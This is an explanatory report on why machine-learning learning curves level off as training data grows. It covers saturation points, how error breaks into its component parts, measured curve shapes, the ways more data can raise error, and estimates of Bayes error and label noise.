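# Plateaus and ceilings in learning curves: when more training data stops improving performance

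## What is a learning curve, and what counts as a plateau?

A learning curve shows how a machine-learning method's error changes as its training set grows. Most curves fall steeply at first and then level off. The level stretch is a plateau, where more examples of the same kind barely reduce the error.

The learning curves in this report come from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that include the right answer. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph or an email, with a label, such as "cat" or "spam". A learning algorithm takes a set of these pairs, called the training set, and returns a model, a rule that assigns a label to any input, including inputs outside the training set. Language models also learn this way. The input is a stretch of text and the label is the next token (a word or a piece of one), which the text already contains, so nobody has to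 write the labels.

A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. The simplest one for classification is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average over many examples is the error rate. For predicting a quantity, such as a price, the usual choice is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. For language models, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of one gives a loss of zero.

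A low loss on the training set is little evidence that a model will do well on new data, since a program that only stores its examples can reach zero loss on them. Researchers therefore keep part of the labelled data out of training and measure the error on this test set.

### The learning curve and the training curve

The formal definition has two steps. Suppose that the examples come at random from some probability distribution *P* over pairs of inputs *x* and labels *y*. The risk of a model *h* is its average loss over everything *P* can produce, with each case weighted by its probability:

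$$R(h) = \int L(y, h(x))\, dP(x,y)$$

Risk belongs to one finished model, and a method can be lucky or unlucky in the examples it happens to get. So Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review of the field, average over training sets as well. For a learning method *A* and training sets *S* of size *n*, the learning curve is

$$\bar{R}_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{S_n \sim P^n}\,\big[R(A(S_n))\big]$$

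plotted against *n*. In words: draw *n* examples, train on them, take the risk of the resulting model, and average that risk over all the draws that could have occurred. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, also average over the method's own randomness, such as the random numbers from which a neural network starts.

Nobody can compute this quantity exactly, because *P* is unknown. In practice, researchers pick a series of training-set sizes, train several times at each size on different random subsets, and average the test errors. Most methods also have settings that a person or a search program must choose, and the best values often depend on *n*. Viering and Loog warn that tuning these settings only once gives a worse curve than the method could achieve, so researchers should ideally retune them for every training set.

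Many methods learn in steps, passing over the same training set repeatedly and adjusting the model a little each time. A plot of error against the number of steps or passes, with the training set fixed, is a training curve, though papers on neural networks often call it a learning curve too. Mohr and van Rijn relate the two by writing both as one function *C(a, s, t)*, the error of method *a* after *t* steps on *s* examples. A training curve shows how the error changes with *t* when *s* is fixed, and a learning curve shows how it changes with *s* when training always runs until it makes no more progress. Each point on a learning curve is therefore the end of a training curve or, strictly, the average of the ends of many.

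If a model trains on 10,000 photographs and its test error stops falling after the twentieth pass, more passes over those photographs won't help, but another 10,000 photographs might still cut the error considerably. Plots of error against training steps and against dataset size are most alike when training goes through the data only once, as is common for language models, because every step then uses new examples. Even then, a point partway through a long run differs from the end of a shorter run planned for that amount of data.

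Novikov (2026) in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* adds a third plot, the scaling law, which gives the loss as a function of model size, data and computation together. Novikov advises against interpreting a claim about a curve's shape until its author has named the horizontal axis.

### Limit, saturation point and plateau

Researchers generally assume that a learning curve converges, and Mohr and van Rijn call the value it approaches the limit performance of the method. The saturation point is the training-set size after which the curve stays within a small distance ε of that limit. The plateau is the part of the curve to the right of the saturation point.

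Take a made-up method whose error rate on *n* examples is

$$e(n) = 0.04 + n^{-1/2}$$

The first term is constant and the second shrinks towards zero, so the error approaches 4%, which is the limit performance. The second term is a power law, a shape that many measured curves roughly follow.

| Training examples | Error | Distance from the limit (percentage points) | Gain from doubling the data (percentage points) |
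|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0% | 10.0 | 2.93 |
| 1,000 | 7.2% | 3.2 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 4.5% | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.1% | 0.1 | 0.03 |

For this curve, the saturation point is 10,000 examples with a tolerance of one percentage point, 40,000 with half a point, and a million with a tenth of a point, even though the method and data are the same. The saturation point is 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance quadruples it. A claim that a method "saturates at 40,000 examples" is therefore incomplete without the tolerance. The right tolerance depends on the use. Over a million decisions, an error rate of 4.5% instead of 4.0% means 5,000 extra mistakes.

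An older definition, which Mohr and van Rijn quote from Provost and colleagues, allows no tolerance. It puts the saturation point at the training set size below which accuracy is lower and above which accuracy is no higher. If we apply this definition literally, the curve in the table has no saturation point, because its error never stops falling.

The tolerance has to hold for all larger training sizes, since some error curves turn upwards. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of measured learning curves, includes cases of "dipping", where the error gets worse with more data and does not recover. On such a curve, the limit performance is worse than the best performance reached earlier, so a low point in the middle is not a saturation point.

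The saturation point is also hard to find in practice because it depends on the limit, which no experiment can reach. There is no general theoretical way around this. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) cites a theorem that for every learning algorithm, there is some distribution of examples on which the expected risk approaches the lowest possible risk arbitrarily slowly, so no training-set size is large enough for every problem.

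Mohr and van Rijn also define a marker that needs no knowledge of the limit. The pre-exponential point is the smallest measured size *s* at which multiplying the data by a factor *b* improves the error by less than δ:

$$C(a, s) - C(a, b \cdot s) < \delta$$

They suggest 2 or 10 for *b* and 0.01 or 0.001 for δ. With *b* = 2, the pre-exponential point is where doubling the data starts to reduce the error by less than δ. In the example, with δ at one percentage point, this happens at 858 examples, where the error is 7.4%. That is far from a plateau, because enough data would still remove almost half of the remaining error, though reaching 4.5% would take some 47 times as many examples. With δ at a tenth of a point, the pre-exponential point moves to about 85,800 examples, past the half-point saturation point. The pre-exponential point can therefore come before or after the saturation point,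 and it is mainly useful as a warning that each further gain will need a multiple of the data already collected.

Another stopping point, which Mohr and van Rijn call utility-based, is the training set size beyond which more examples cost more than the improvement is worth. Suppose that each label costs 10 cents and each percentage point of error costs the model's owner $1,000. On the example curve, the total cost is then lowest at about 6,300 examples, where the error is about 5.3%. If the price of a label falls to one cent, the best size rises to about 29,000. The curve is the same in both cases, and the error is still falling at 6,300 examples, but at 10 cents a label the further improvement isn't worth the price.

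Whether a curve looks flat also depends on its axes. On a linear axis that runs to a million examples, the example curve looks flat over most of its width. Viering and Loog recommend considering a logarithmic axis for *n*, on which each doubling takes up the same width, because a linear axis can hide small gains that are still worth having.

Mohr and van Rijn call an interval of almost constant performance an intermediate plateau if it is not the final one. Early psychologists of learning used "plateau" in this sense. In 1899, William Bryan and Noble Harter reported on telegraphy students they had tested weekly for over half a year. The students' sending improved steadily, while their receiving stalled several times and then rose again. As Tan, Durlach and colleagues (1997) recount in *Reception of Morse code through motional, vibrotactile, and auditory stimulation*, Bryan and Harter took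 the stalls as evidence that a student learns to receive single letters first, then common words, then short phrases. Psychologists of the time disputed whether such plateaus were real, according to *Plateaus and Asymptotes*, which distinguishes a plateau from an asymptote, the level that a learner approaches in the end. Machine learning researchers blur this distinction by using "plateau" for the final stretch.

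The term "learning curve" comes from psychology. Viering and Loog trace the English term to 1903 and the idea to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who reported in 1885 how many repetitions a person needs to memorise increasingly long lists of meaningless syllables. Ebbinghaus tested recall of the same material the subject had studied, so his measure is closer to training error than to error on new examples. In 1958, Frank Rosenblatt used the term for a training curve of the perceptron, an early neural network.

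### Four parts of the error

The level at which a learning curve flattens depends on where the remaining error comes from. Learning theory divides this error into four parts, and only one of them reliably shrinks as the training set grows.

Four models make the split precise. The first is the best predictor of any kind, whose risk is *R\**. The second, *f*, is the best predictor in the model class, meaning the set of all rules that the chosen kind of model can express. The third, *f̂ₙ*, is the member of that class with the lowest error on the *n* training examples. The last, *f̃ₙ*, is the model that the training run actually returns. Its risk is

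$$R(\tilde f_n) = R^* + \big[R(f) - R^*\big] + \big[R(\hat f_n) - R(f)\big] + \big[R(\tilde f_n) - R(\hat f_n)\big]$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation always holds. The terms on the right are, in order, the irreducible error, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) credits the optimisation term to Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet, who studied learning under a limited computing budget.

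Irreducible error, also called Bayes error, exists because the input does not always determine the label. For example, two patients can have identical records even though only one has the disease. If 96% of patients with a given record are healthy, the best possible rule is to predict that they are all healthy, which is wrong 4% of the time. More records of the same kind would not lower this error, but an extra measurement on each patient might, because irreducible error depends on which inputs are available.

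Approximation error is the error caused by restricting the model class. If one category fills a disc and the other surrounds it, no straight line separates them, so a method that can draw only straight lines keeps making mistakes however many points it gets. Novikov states that this part of the error does not depend on the sample size, which is true as long as the model class stays the same. A team that moves to a larger model as its data grows also lowers the approximation error, but it has changed the method and moved to another learning curve.

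Estimation error comes from having finitely many examples. The model that fits the training set best has partly fitted chance features of that set, and a different sample would have led to a different model. As *n* grows, the average loss on the training set estimates the risk more accurately, and under standard conditions on the model class the estimation error shrinks towards zero. This decrease gives a learning curve its downward slope. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) describes a trade-off in which a richer model class lowers the approximation error but can raise the estimation error at a given *n*.

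Optimisation error arises because training rarely finds the exact best fit. Novikov gives the simple case of stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size η. This method adjusts a model in small steps, each computed from a random part of the training set. Under assumptions simpler than those of a real neural network, the expected training objective levels off at ησ²/(2μ) above its minimum, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the steps and μ measures how sharply the objective curves. Further steps do not lower this floor, but a smaller step size does. In practice, optimisation error can be negative, because *f̂ₙ* is best on the training set and not on new data, so a run that stops early sometimes returns a better model. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) avoids this by measuring optimisation error on the training set alone.

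More data does not remove optimisation error and can make it worse. According to the 2017 work on federated optimisation, reaching the same optimisation error usually takes more computation with a larger training set. A team that doubles its data without adding computation may therefore see little improvement even though its estimation error is still falling. Bottou and Bousquet argued that when computation is the limiting factor, a rough fit to all the examples can still beat a precise fit to some of them.

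The limit performance of a method is thus the irreducible error plus the approximation error, plus any optimisation error that persists at large *n*. A learning curve shows only the total. In the worked example, the 4% could be entirely irreducible, or it could be 1% irreducible error and 3% approximation error from a model that is too simple. The learning curve would be identical in both cases, but a richer model could remove up to three percentage points of error in the second case and none in the first.

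## What shapes do measured learning curves take?

In most measured learning curves, error falls roughly as a power law or an exponential as training data increases. In a sizeable minority, error rises at some point, and in some of those it never comes back down.

### Three regions

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured learning curves for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained on random subsets of each dataset, starting as low as 0.1% and roughly doubling the size each time. For each subset, they searched for the model size and settings that gave the lowest error on held-out data. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

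A learning curve can be divided into three regions. In the small-data region, the model does no better than the best guess that ignores the input. In the power-law region, the error falls as *αn⁻ᵇ*, where *n* is the number of training examples and *α* and *b* are constants. In the last region, the curve is flat because only irreducible error remains.

In the power-law region they found values of *b* between 0.07 and 0.35, depending on the domain, while most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. The smaller the exponent, the more data it takes to cut the error by a given fraction. For German-to-English translation *b* was about 0.128, so doubling the data cut the error by about 8.5%, and halving the error would take about 225 times as much data. With an exponent of 0.5, halving it would take four times as much. Better architectures lowered the curves but did not appear to change their exponents.

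In these curves, the model can grow with the data. When Hestness and colleagues fixed the size of a translation model, its error followed a power law plus a constant, as the theory they were testing predicts for a model that runs out of capacity.

The third region was mostly a prediction, since Hestness and colleagues reached it on toy problems but in none of their real applications. A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), placed most large-scale applications of the time in the power-law region and described a final irreducible region as "likely". Viering and Loog are also cautious about the power-law region, because Hestness and colleagues did not compare the power law with other formulas or analyse how well it fitted.

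For other methods, the studies that Viering and Loog review disagree. One found that a power law fitted decision trees best on 12 of 14 datasets. Another, with 121 datasets, found that an exponential with a floor fitted best in 64 cases and a power law with a floor in 13. In a third, neural networks trained on four synthetic problems had exponential curves when the inputs were binary and power-law curves when they were real numbers, whether or not a straight line could separate the classes.

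### Why the task's statistics shape the curve

A simple counting model explains how this can happen. Suppose that every input belongs to one of many distinct situations, and that situation *k* comes up with probability *pₖ*. The learner handles a situation correctly once it has seen it, and never forgets. After *D* examples, the chance that situation *k* has not yet come up is (1 − *pₖ*)ᴰ. The unlearned share, meaning the probability that the next case is an unseen situation, is therefore

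$$x(D) = \sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^D$$

If there are *K* situations and all are equally common, every *pₖ* is 1/*K* and the sum becomes

$$x(D) = (1 - 1/K)^D \approx e^{-D/K}$$

This is an exponential curve. Doubling the data squares the unlearned share, so a share of 10% becomes 1% and then 0.01%.

Now suppose that the frequencies follow a power law, *pₖ* = *ζk*^−(1+β), where *ζ* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A few situations are then very common and a long tail of others is rare. After *D* examples, the learner has probably met the situations with *pₖ* above 1/*D*, which are those with *k* below about (*ζD*)^(1/(1+β)). The total probability of everything beyond rank *k* is proportional to *k*^−β. Substituting the first expression into the second gives an unlearned share proportional to *D*^−β/(1+β), which is a power law. Novikov does the calculation more carefully,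 replacing the sum by an integral, and also gets the constant in front. With *c* standing for β/(1+β), the result is

$$x(D) \approx (1-c)\,\zeta^{\,1-c}\,\Gamma(c)\,D^{-c}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(*c*) is constant for a given β. The table compares 1,000 equally common situations with a power law at β = 1, where the exponent is one half.

| Examples seen | Unlearned share, equal frequencies | Unlearned share, power-law frequencies |
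|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.69% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 0.22% |

The power-law learner starts far ahead because a few common situations cover most cases. It then improves slowly because most new examples repeat situations it has already seen. Improvement is slower still when rare situations make up a larger share of cases. In this model, the translation exponent of 0.128 would require frequencies that fall as about *k*^−1.15.

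Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had already built a toy model of this kind to produce power laws with exponents other than the usual 0.5 and 1. Novikov notes that researchers studying debugging, assembly and repair work independently arrived at the same formula.

Viering and Loog give an example in which a single real method produces both shapes. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new case the label of the most similar training example. If two equally common classes lie far apart, it errs only when all *n* training examples come from the wrong class, so its error is exactly 2⁻ⁿ. If instead the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an input *x* belongs to the first class with probability *x*, the error is

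$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{3n+5}{2(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)}$$

The second term shrinks as a power law, and the error is 34.4% at ten examples. The curve then levels off at one third. The best possible rule for this problem has an error of 25%, so part of the plateau is due to the method rather than the task.

Novikov acknowledges two weaknesses in the counting model. It leaves out generalisation, since in the model knowing one situation never helps with another. Other mechanisms can also produce power laws, such as averaging many learners that improve exponentially at different rates, or an optimiser that reduces different components of the error at different speeds. The shape of a curve therefore cannot identify the mechanism behind it.

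### Data built from reusable parts

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, address the missing generalisation. They generate artificial data by replacing a class label with a short string of hidden symbols, then replacing each hidden symbol with a string of lower-level symbols, and so on for *L* levels until only visible tokens are left. Each symbol has *m* possible replacements, called production rules. A network trained on the result sees only the tokens and the label.

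Strings that come from the same hidden symbol have the same statistical relation to the label. With enough data, this relation stands out from sampling noise, and a network can then treat the strings as interchangeable. Cagnetta and colleagues derive the learning curve by assuming that a network learns each rule when its correlation becomes detectable.

When all rules are equally common, the error stays high and then drops sharply at around *vmᴸ* examples, where *v* is the number of symbols available at each level. When the rules at one level have power-law frequencies, falling as *k*^−(1+a), the error for *P* examples eventually becomes

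$$\varepsilon(P) \simeq s^{L-1}\left(\frac{P}{v\,m^{L-1}}\right)^{-a/(1+a)}$$

where *s* is the length of each string. The exponent is the one from the counting model. The hierarchy determines where the power law begins, at about *vm*^(L−1) examples, which is 10,000 for two levels with *v* = *m* = 100. It also sets the factor in front, because an input contains *s*^(L−1) bottom-level strings and the network must recognise all of them. Deep convolutional networks, a type often used for images, closely followed the predicted curves.

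In these data, the probability of a complete input shrinks exponentially with its length, so a training set contains almost none of the possible inputs, and a lookup table would fail. The networks reach the counting model's exponent by learning parts that recur in new combinations, so the curve depends on how often those parts occur rather than how often whole inputs do.

In next-token prediction, by contrast, the network learns to use increasingly long stretches of context. Each further level of the hierarchy needs about *m*² times as much data, and learning it multiplies the loss above its floor by *m/v*^(s−1). With the values in one of their experiments (*v* = 32, *m* = 8, *s* = 2), a 64-fold increase in data cuts this excess loss to a quarter, which is a power law with exponent one third. How common each rule is affects the floor and the finer details of the curve but not the exponent.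 Cagnetta and colleagues conclude that the hierarchical structure of language is a prime candidate for explaining the scaling of language models. But their artificial language is much simpler than a real one, because its trees all have the same shape and a symbol's meaning never depends on its context.

### How many real curves misbehave?

Under all of these models, the error never rises with more data. *LCDB 1.1* can be used to test this on real tabular data. It covers 28 classification methods on 265 datasets, 72 of them from a curated benchmark that leaves out overly easy ones. Training sizes start at 16 examples and grow by about 9% at a time. Each point on a curve averages 25 runs with different data splits.

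The team calls a curve well-behaved if it is monotone (the error never rises) and convex (each additional example helps less than the one before). To test for monotonicity, they find the largest rise in error from a smaller training size to a larger one, then apply a paired t-test to the 25 runs at those two sizes. Because the largest of many differences will often look significant by chance, they divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of pairs. A curve with 50 sizes has 1,225 pairs, so a rise counts only if its p-value is below 0.00004. To test for convexity, they check whether the error at some size lies above the straight line joining the errors at a smaller and a larger size, and they correct for the number of triples.

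On the 72 curated datasets, without rescaling the inputs, 11.1% of curves were non-monotone, 10.3% were non-convex, and 14.3% were at least one of the two. Noise alone would produce such violations in at most 5% of curves, and the strict threshold probably misses some real ones. The same tests found violations in 8.1% of curves in an older version of the database, which has fewer training sizes per curve.

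A few methods account for most of the violations. The table shows the percentage of ill-behaved curves on the 72 datasets for raw inputs and for two common forms of feature scaling. Min-max scaling makes each input column run from 0 to 1, and standardisation gives each column a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

| Method | No scaling | Min-max | Standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All methods | 14.3 | 13.5 | 11.2 |
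| Support vector machine, sigmoid kernel | 65.3 | 62.5 | 47.2 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 48.6 | 48.6 | 51.4 |
| Multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) | 29.2 | 19.4 | 6.9 |
| Ridge classifier (penalised least squares) | 20.8 | 5.6 | 18.1 |
| Nearest centroid | 5.6 | 18.1 | 6.9 |
| Random forest | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The ridge classifier and the neural network each improve with a different kind of feature scaling, while scaling makes nearest centroid worse. Some of the neural network's problems came from the software library, which feeds it examples in batches. At certain training sizes the last batch holds only one or a few examples, which disturbs training and causes peaks in the learning curve. Standardisation removes these peaks.

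The team ran every method with its default settings because tuning them all at every size would have taken too much computing time. The 14.3% therefore applies to untuned methods on mostly small tables, and it may not hold for a carefully tuned neural network.

### How more data can raise the error

The error of linear discriminant analysis usually peaks where the number of training examples *n* is close to the number of input features *d*. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains the same peak in least squares, the standard way to fit a linear formula. In this example, the true relationship is also linear, with *d* coefficients whose squares add up to one, and each label has random noise with variance σ². Training minimises the squared error on the examples by gradient descent, starting with all coefficients at zero.

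With fewer examples than features, many sets of coefficients fit the training labels perfectly, and gradient descent finds the set with the smallest sum of squares. The excess error, meaning the error above the irreducible σ², is then approximately

$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{d}\right) + \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n} \qquad (n < d)$$

The first term comes from the part of the true relationship that the examples do not yet determine, and it falls steadily as *n* grows. The second term comes from fitting the noise in the labels, and it grows without limit as *n* approaches *d*. Once *n* exceeds *d*, only the noise contributes, and the excess error is about σ²*d*/(*n* − *d*). With Nakkiran's values of 1,000 features and σ = 0.1, the formulas give the following.

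| Examples | Unrevealed signal | Fitted noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 950 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,010 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

As training examples are added, the model's error falls, rises to a peak and falls again, a pattern researchers call sample-wise double descent. At 990 examples, the model is no better than one that always predicts zero.

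The noise does so much damage near the peak because each new example is almost a combination of the earlier ones, and the model must use the small part that points in a new direction to fit the new label exactly. If that part has size 0.05 and the label is off by 0.1, the coefficient in that direction will be wrong by 2. This adds 4 to the squared error, four times the size of the entire signal. The damage is smaller with far fewer examples than features, because the new part of each example is large, and with far more examples than features, because the model can no longer fit every label exactly and averages the noise out.

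On this curve, the excess error stays between 0.19 and 0.21 from 850 to 920 examples but is 0.01 at 2,000. A team that stopped at 920 might mistake the flat stretch for a plateau at the limit of performance.

*Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives the distribution of the prediction error, not just its average, so that confidence intervals at two sample sizes can confirm that error rises with more data. Researchers first observed this peak in error in 1989, in a classifier based on least squares, according to Loog and Viering's *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022). A penalty on large coefficients can remove the peak, but only if its strength is carefully tuned.

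Loog and Viering describe several other ways in which more data can hurt. One is dipping, in which the error rises and never recovers. It requires a model class that does not contain the right answer and a training procedure that minimises something other than the measured error. Most classifiers meet the second condition, because the error rate is hard to minimise directly and they minimise a smoother substitute instead. With little data, a linear classifier may happen to draw a good boundary, but with more data it settles on the boundary that is best for the substitute and worse for the error rate. In one constructed problem, every linear classifier that minimises one of the usual convex substitutes ends up with an error rate close to 100%.

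Loog, Viering and a colleague proved in 2019 that squared error on new data can rise with more training data even when training minimises squared error. They could construct problems in which this happens at any chosen training size, so the rise does not depend on the size of the model. On these problems the error eventually falls again.

A third group concerns Bayesian methods, which start from a prior belief and update it with each example. Suppose a learner is predicting flips of a fair coin and initially considers every possible bias equally likely. Before any flips, the learner predicts heads with probability one half, which is correct, and the expected loss is 0.693. After one flip, it predicts the side that came up with probability two thirds, and the expected loss rises to 0.752. The loss reaches 0.765 after two flips, then slowly falls back toward 0.693. Any prior that starts out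 close to the truth can produce a bump like this. A broader peak can appear when the model's assumptions are wrong, for example when it assumes all examples are equally noisy but half of them have no noise.

General remedies exist for classification methods that get worse with more data. One is a wrapper that trains a new model as data arrives but replaces the old one only if the new one does significantly better on separate validation data. In experiments, the wrapped method sometimes learned more slowly. Later work proved that any classification method can be made monotone in its error rate. A learner that only memorises, giving each input the label most often seen with it, is already monotone, much like the learner in the counting model.

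### How common is a final plateau?

None of these collections counts final plateaus. *LCDB 1.1* labels 5.9% of curves on the curated datasets as flat, and 8.5% on all 265, but it calls a curve flat only if it barely changes over its entire length. Some curves are flat because the dataset is so easy that the method has finished learning by the smallest training size. Others are flat because the input columns have very different ranges. For a support vector machine with a polynomial kernel, 19.4% of the curves on the curated datasets were flat without scaling and 2.8% with min-max scaling, so the method could still learn from the same data once the columns had comparable ranges.

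Curves that fall and then level off are harder to count because they might start to fall again beyond the last measured size, and most tables in the database are too small to check. The team warns that some of its classifications, especially dipping, might change if the curves were longer. Fits of a power law with a floor suggest that many curves have a nonzero limit, but the fitted floor is usually an extrapolation beyond the data.

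Learning curves in deep learning are longer, but few show clearly where improvement ends. Viering and Loog describe a large image classification study in which accuracy curves visibly levelled off over several orders of magnitude of data. The study presumed that accuracy had reached its maximum, but acknowledged that this could not explain the results on every dataset.

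## How much of the remaining error lies in the task, the labels or the test?

A learning curve can level off above zero error even when the model has nothing left to learn. The inputs may not determine the right answer, the labels may contain mistakes, or the test may count correct answers as wrong. Researchers can estimate how much of the remaining error comes from these sources, but for some datasets the estimates range from about a third to all of it.

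### The lowest possible error

For a task with two classes, the irreducible error, or Bayes error, has a simple formula. Let *p(x)* be the probability that a case with input *x* belongs to the positive class. The best possible rule always picks the likelier class, so it is wrong with probability *p(x)* or 1 − *p(x)*, whichever is smaller. The Bayes error is the average of this over all inputs:

$$R^* = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\min(p(x),\, 1-p(x))\big]$$

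With more than two classes, the term inside the average becomes one minus the probability of the likeliest class.

Suppose a clinic's records sort patients into two equally large groups. In group A, 95% of patients have a certain disease, and in group B, 70% do. The best rule predicts the disease for everyone. It errs on 5% of group A and 30% of group B, which averages 17.5%, and adding more patients cannot bring a learning curve below that. Now the clinic adds a blood test that splits group B into two halves.

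| Group | Share of patients | Probability of disease | Best prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.95 | disease | 5% |
| B, positive blood test | 25% | 0.95 | disease | 5% |
| B, negative blood test | 25% | 0.45 | no disease | 45% |

The average error is now 15%, although the patients are the same. If the clinic's learning curve has flattened at 17.5%, the clinic needs more measurements per patient.

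An informative measurement does not always lower this floor. If the blood test had split group B into halves with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.55, the best rule would still predict the disease for both halves, and the floor would stay at 17.5%. The floor for the logarithmic loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, would fall from 0.611 to 0.555 in that group. A model's error rate can therefore be at its floor while its probabilities can still improve.

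### Estimating the floor from people's labels

Nobody knows *p(x)* except in invented examples. The error of any trained model is an upper bound on the Bayes error, because the best rule cannot do worse, but the model's error gives no lower bound above zero. No method that uses only ordinary labelled examples can guarantee how fast its estimate of the Bayes error converges.

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, take a shortcut using soft labels. A soft label is a probability, such as "80% likely to be an animal", instead of a verdict. If *cᵢ* is the soft label of case *i*, the estimate is the formula above with an average over *n* cases:

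$$\hat{R}^* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(c_i,\, 1-c_i)$$

The calculation needs no model and no inputs, so a hospital could run it on its doctors' stated confidence without releasing patient records. If the soft labels are exact, the estimate is correct on average, and with 10,000 labels it is within about 0.7 percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time.

People rarely give exact probabilities, so researchers usually ask several labellers to choose a class and use the share who chose each one. This makes the estimate too low. A perfectly ambiguous image should contribute 0.5 to the average. With three labellers, the minority's share is zero a quarter of the time and one third the rest of the time, so the image contributes only 0.25 on average. With 50 labellers it contributes 0.44. The bias is tiny for an image that 95% of people would call an animal, which contributes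 0.0475 on average with three labellers instead of 0.05.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, prove that this bias is always downward. With *m* labellers per case, its size is at most the average over all cases of

$$\min\left\{\frac{p(1-p)}{m\,|2p-1|},\ \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2m}}\right\}$$

The first expression applies to clear cases and shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*, while the second applies to cases near *p* = 0.5 and shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*m*. Datasets with mostly clear cases therefore need fewer labellers.

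The difference is large on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories that researchers often regroup into animals and everything else. A companion dataset, CIFAR-10H, has labels from about 50 people for each of the 10,000 test images. Ushio and colleagues calculate that the earlier theory allowed a bias of up to 55.7 percentage points, more than the 50% error of random guessing. Their own bound is 0.276 percentage points, but a Vision Transformer, a type of neural network for images, has an error of only 0.05% on this task. Because the bound is more than five times that error, it is too loose to show how much the network could still improve.

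Ishida and colleagues regrouped the ten categories in four ways, and each time the estimated floor was, strangely, higher than the Vision Transformer's error. The bias from having few labellers cannot explain this, because it lowers the estimate.

Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the network had overfitted to the test set, which contains near-copies of training images. They tested it on a version of the set with the near-copies replaced and on another made entirely of new photographs. The network's error rose slightly on the first and much more on the second, but stayed below the estimated floor on both.

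Ishida and colleagues then looked at how the two sets of labels were made. The makers of CIFAR-10 searched the internet for category names, shrank the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, and asked people to remove the mislabelled ones. The labellers of CIFAR-10H saw only the shrunken images and had to choose among ten categories. Their task was harder, so they disagreed more, and the formula counted their disagreement as irreducible error. When Ishida and colleagues scored the Vision Transformer on test labels drawn from CIFAR-10H, its error was equal to the floor or slightly above it.

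An error floor applies only to labels produced in the same way as those used to estimate it. Ishida and colleagues collected new labels for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They estimated a floor of 3.48%, and an ordinary network had an error of 3.85% when tested against labels from the same people. A better model could therefore reduce the error by at most about 0.4 percentage points, leaving aside the downward bias in the floor estimate.

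If the soft labels come from a different process than the original labels, Ushio and colleagues correct the estimate with isotonic calibration. The method sorts the cases by soft label, then finds the probabilities that best fit the original yes-or-no labels without decreasing along that order. If labellers were about 80% sure that each image in a group showed an animal, and 99% of those images do, the method replaces 0.8 with roughly 0.99. It needs only one original label per case, and the estimate converges to the true floor as long as the soft labels put the cases in the right order.

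Calibration alone isn't enough to estimate the floor correctly. Probabilities are calibrated if 70% of the cases given a probability of 0.7 are positive, and likewise for every other value. Suppose that half of all cases are positive and the inputs identify them perfectly. The true floor is zero, but a labeller who answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated, and the formula then gives a floor of 50%. Isotonic calibration avoids this only because it starts from soft labels that already rank the cases.

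These methods also work without any inputs. Ishida and colleagues estimated the lowest possible error in predicting which papers a machine-learning conference, ICLR, would accept, using only reviewers' scores and final decisions. It ranged from 6.8% in 2017 to 9.6% in 2022. The estimates assume that each decision is random, with a probability set by the paper's scores. If the organisers also consider something the scores leave out, a predictor with access to it could achieve a lower error.

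### Wrong labels in training and in testing

The labels discussed so far reflect real uncertainty about the correct answer. Labeling mistakes have a different effect, which depends on whether they are in the training set or the test set.

Take test labels first. Suppose that someone flips a random share *r* of the labels in a two-class test, and that the model's true error is *e*. The test counts an error whenever exactly one of the two, the model or the label, is wrong:

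$$e(1-r) + (1-e)\,r = r + (1-2r)\,e$$

At *r* = 5%, a perfect model scores 95%. A model with a true error of 2% scores 93.2%, so its measured error is 6.8%. Halving its true error to 1% raises the score only to 94.1%, which cuts the measured error by about an eighth. The curve appears to approach a plateau at 5% measured error while the model's true error is still halving.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of the test labels in ten popular datasets are wrong. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and people then checked them. Removing or correcting the bad labels left the ranking of models unchanged. Random flips would also leave the ranking unchanged, since in the formula a model with a lower true error always has a lower measured error.

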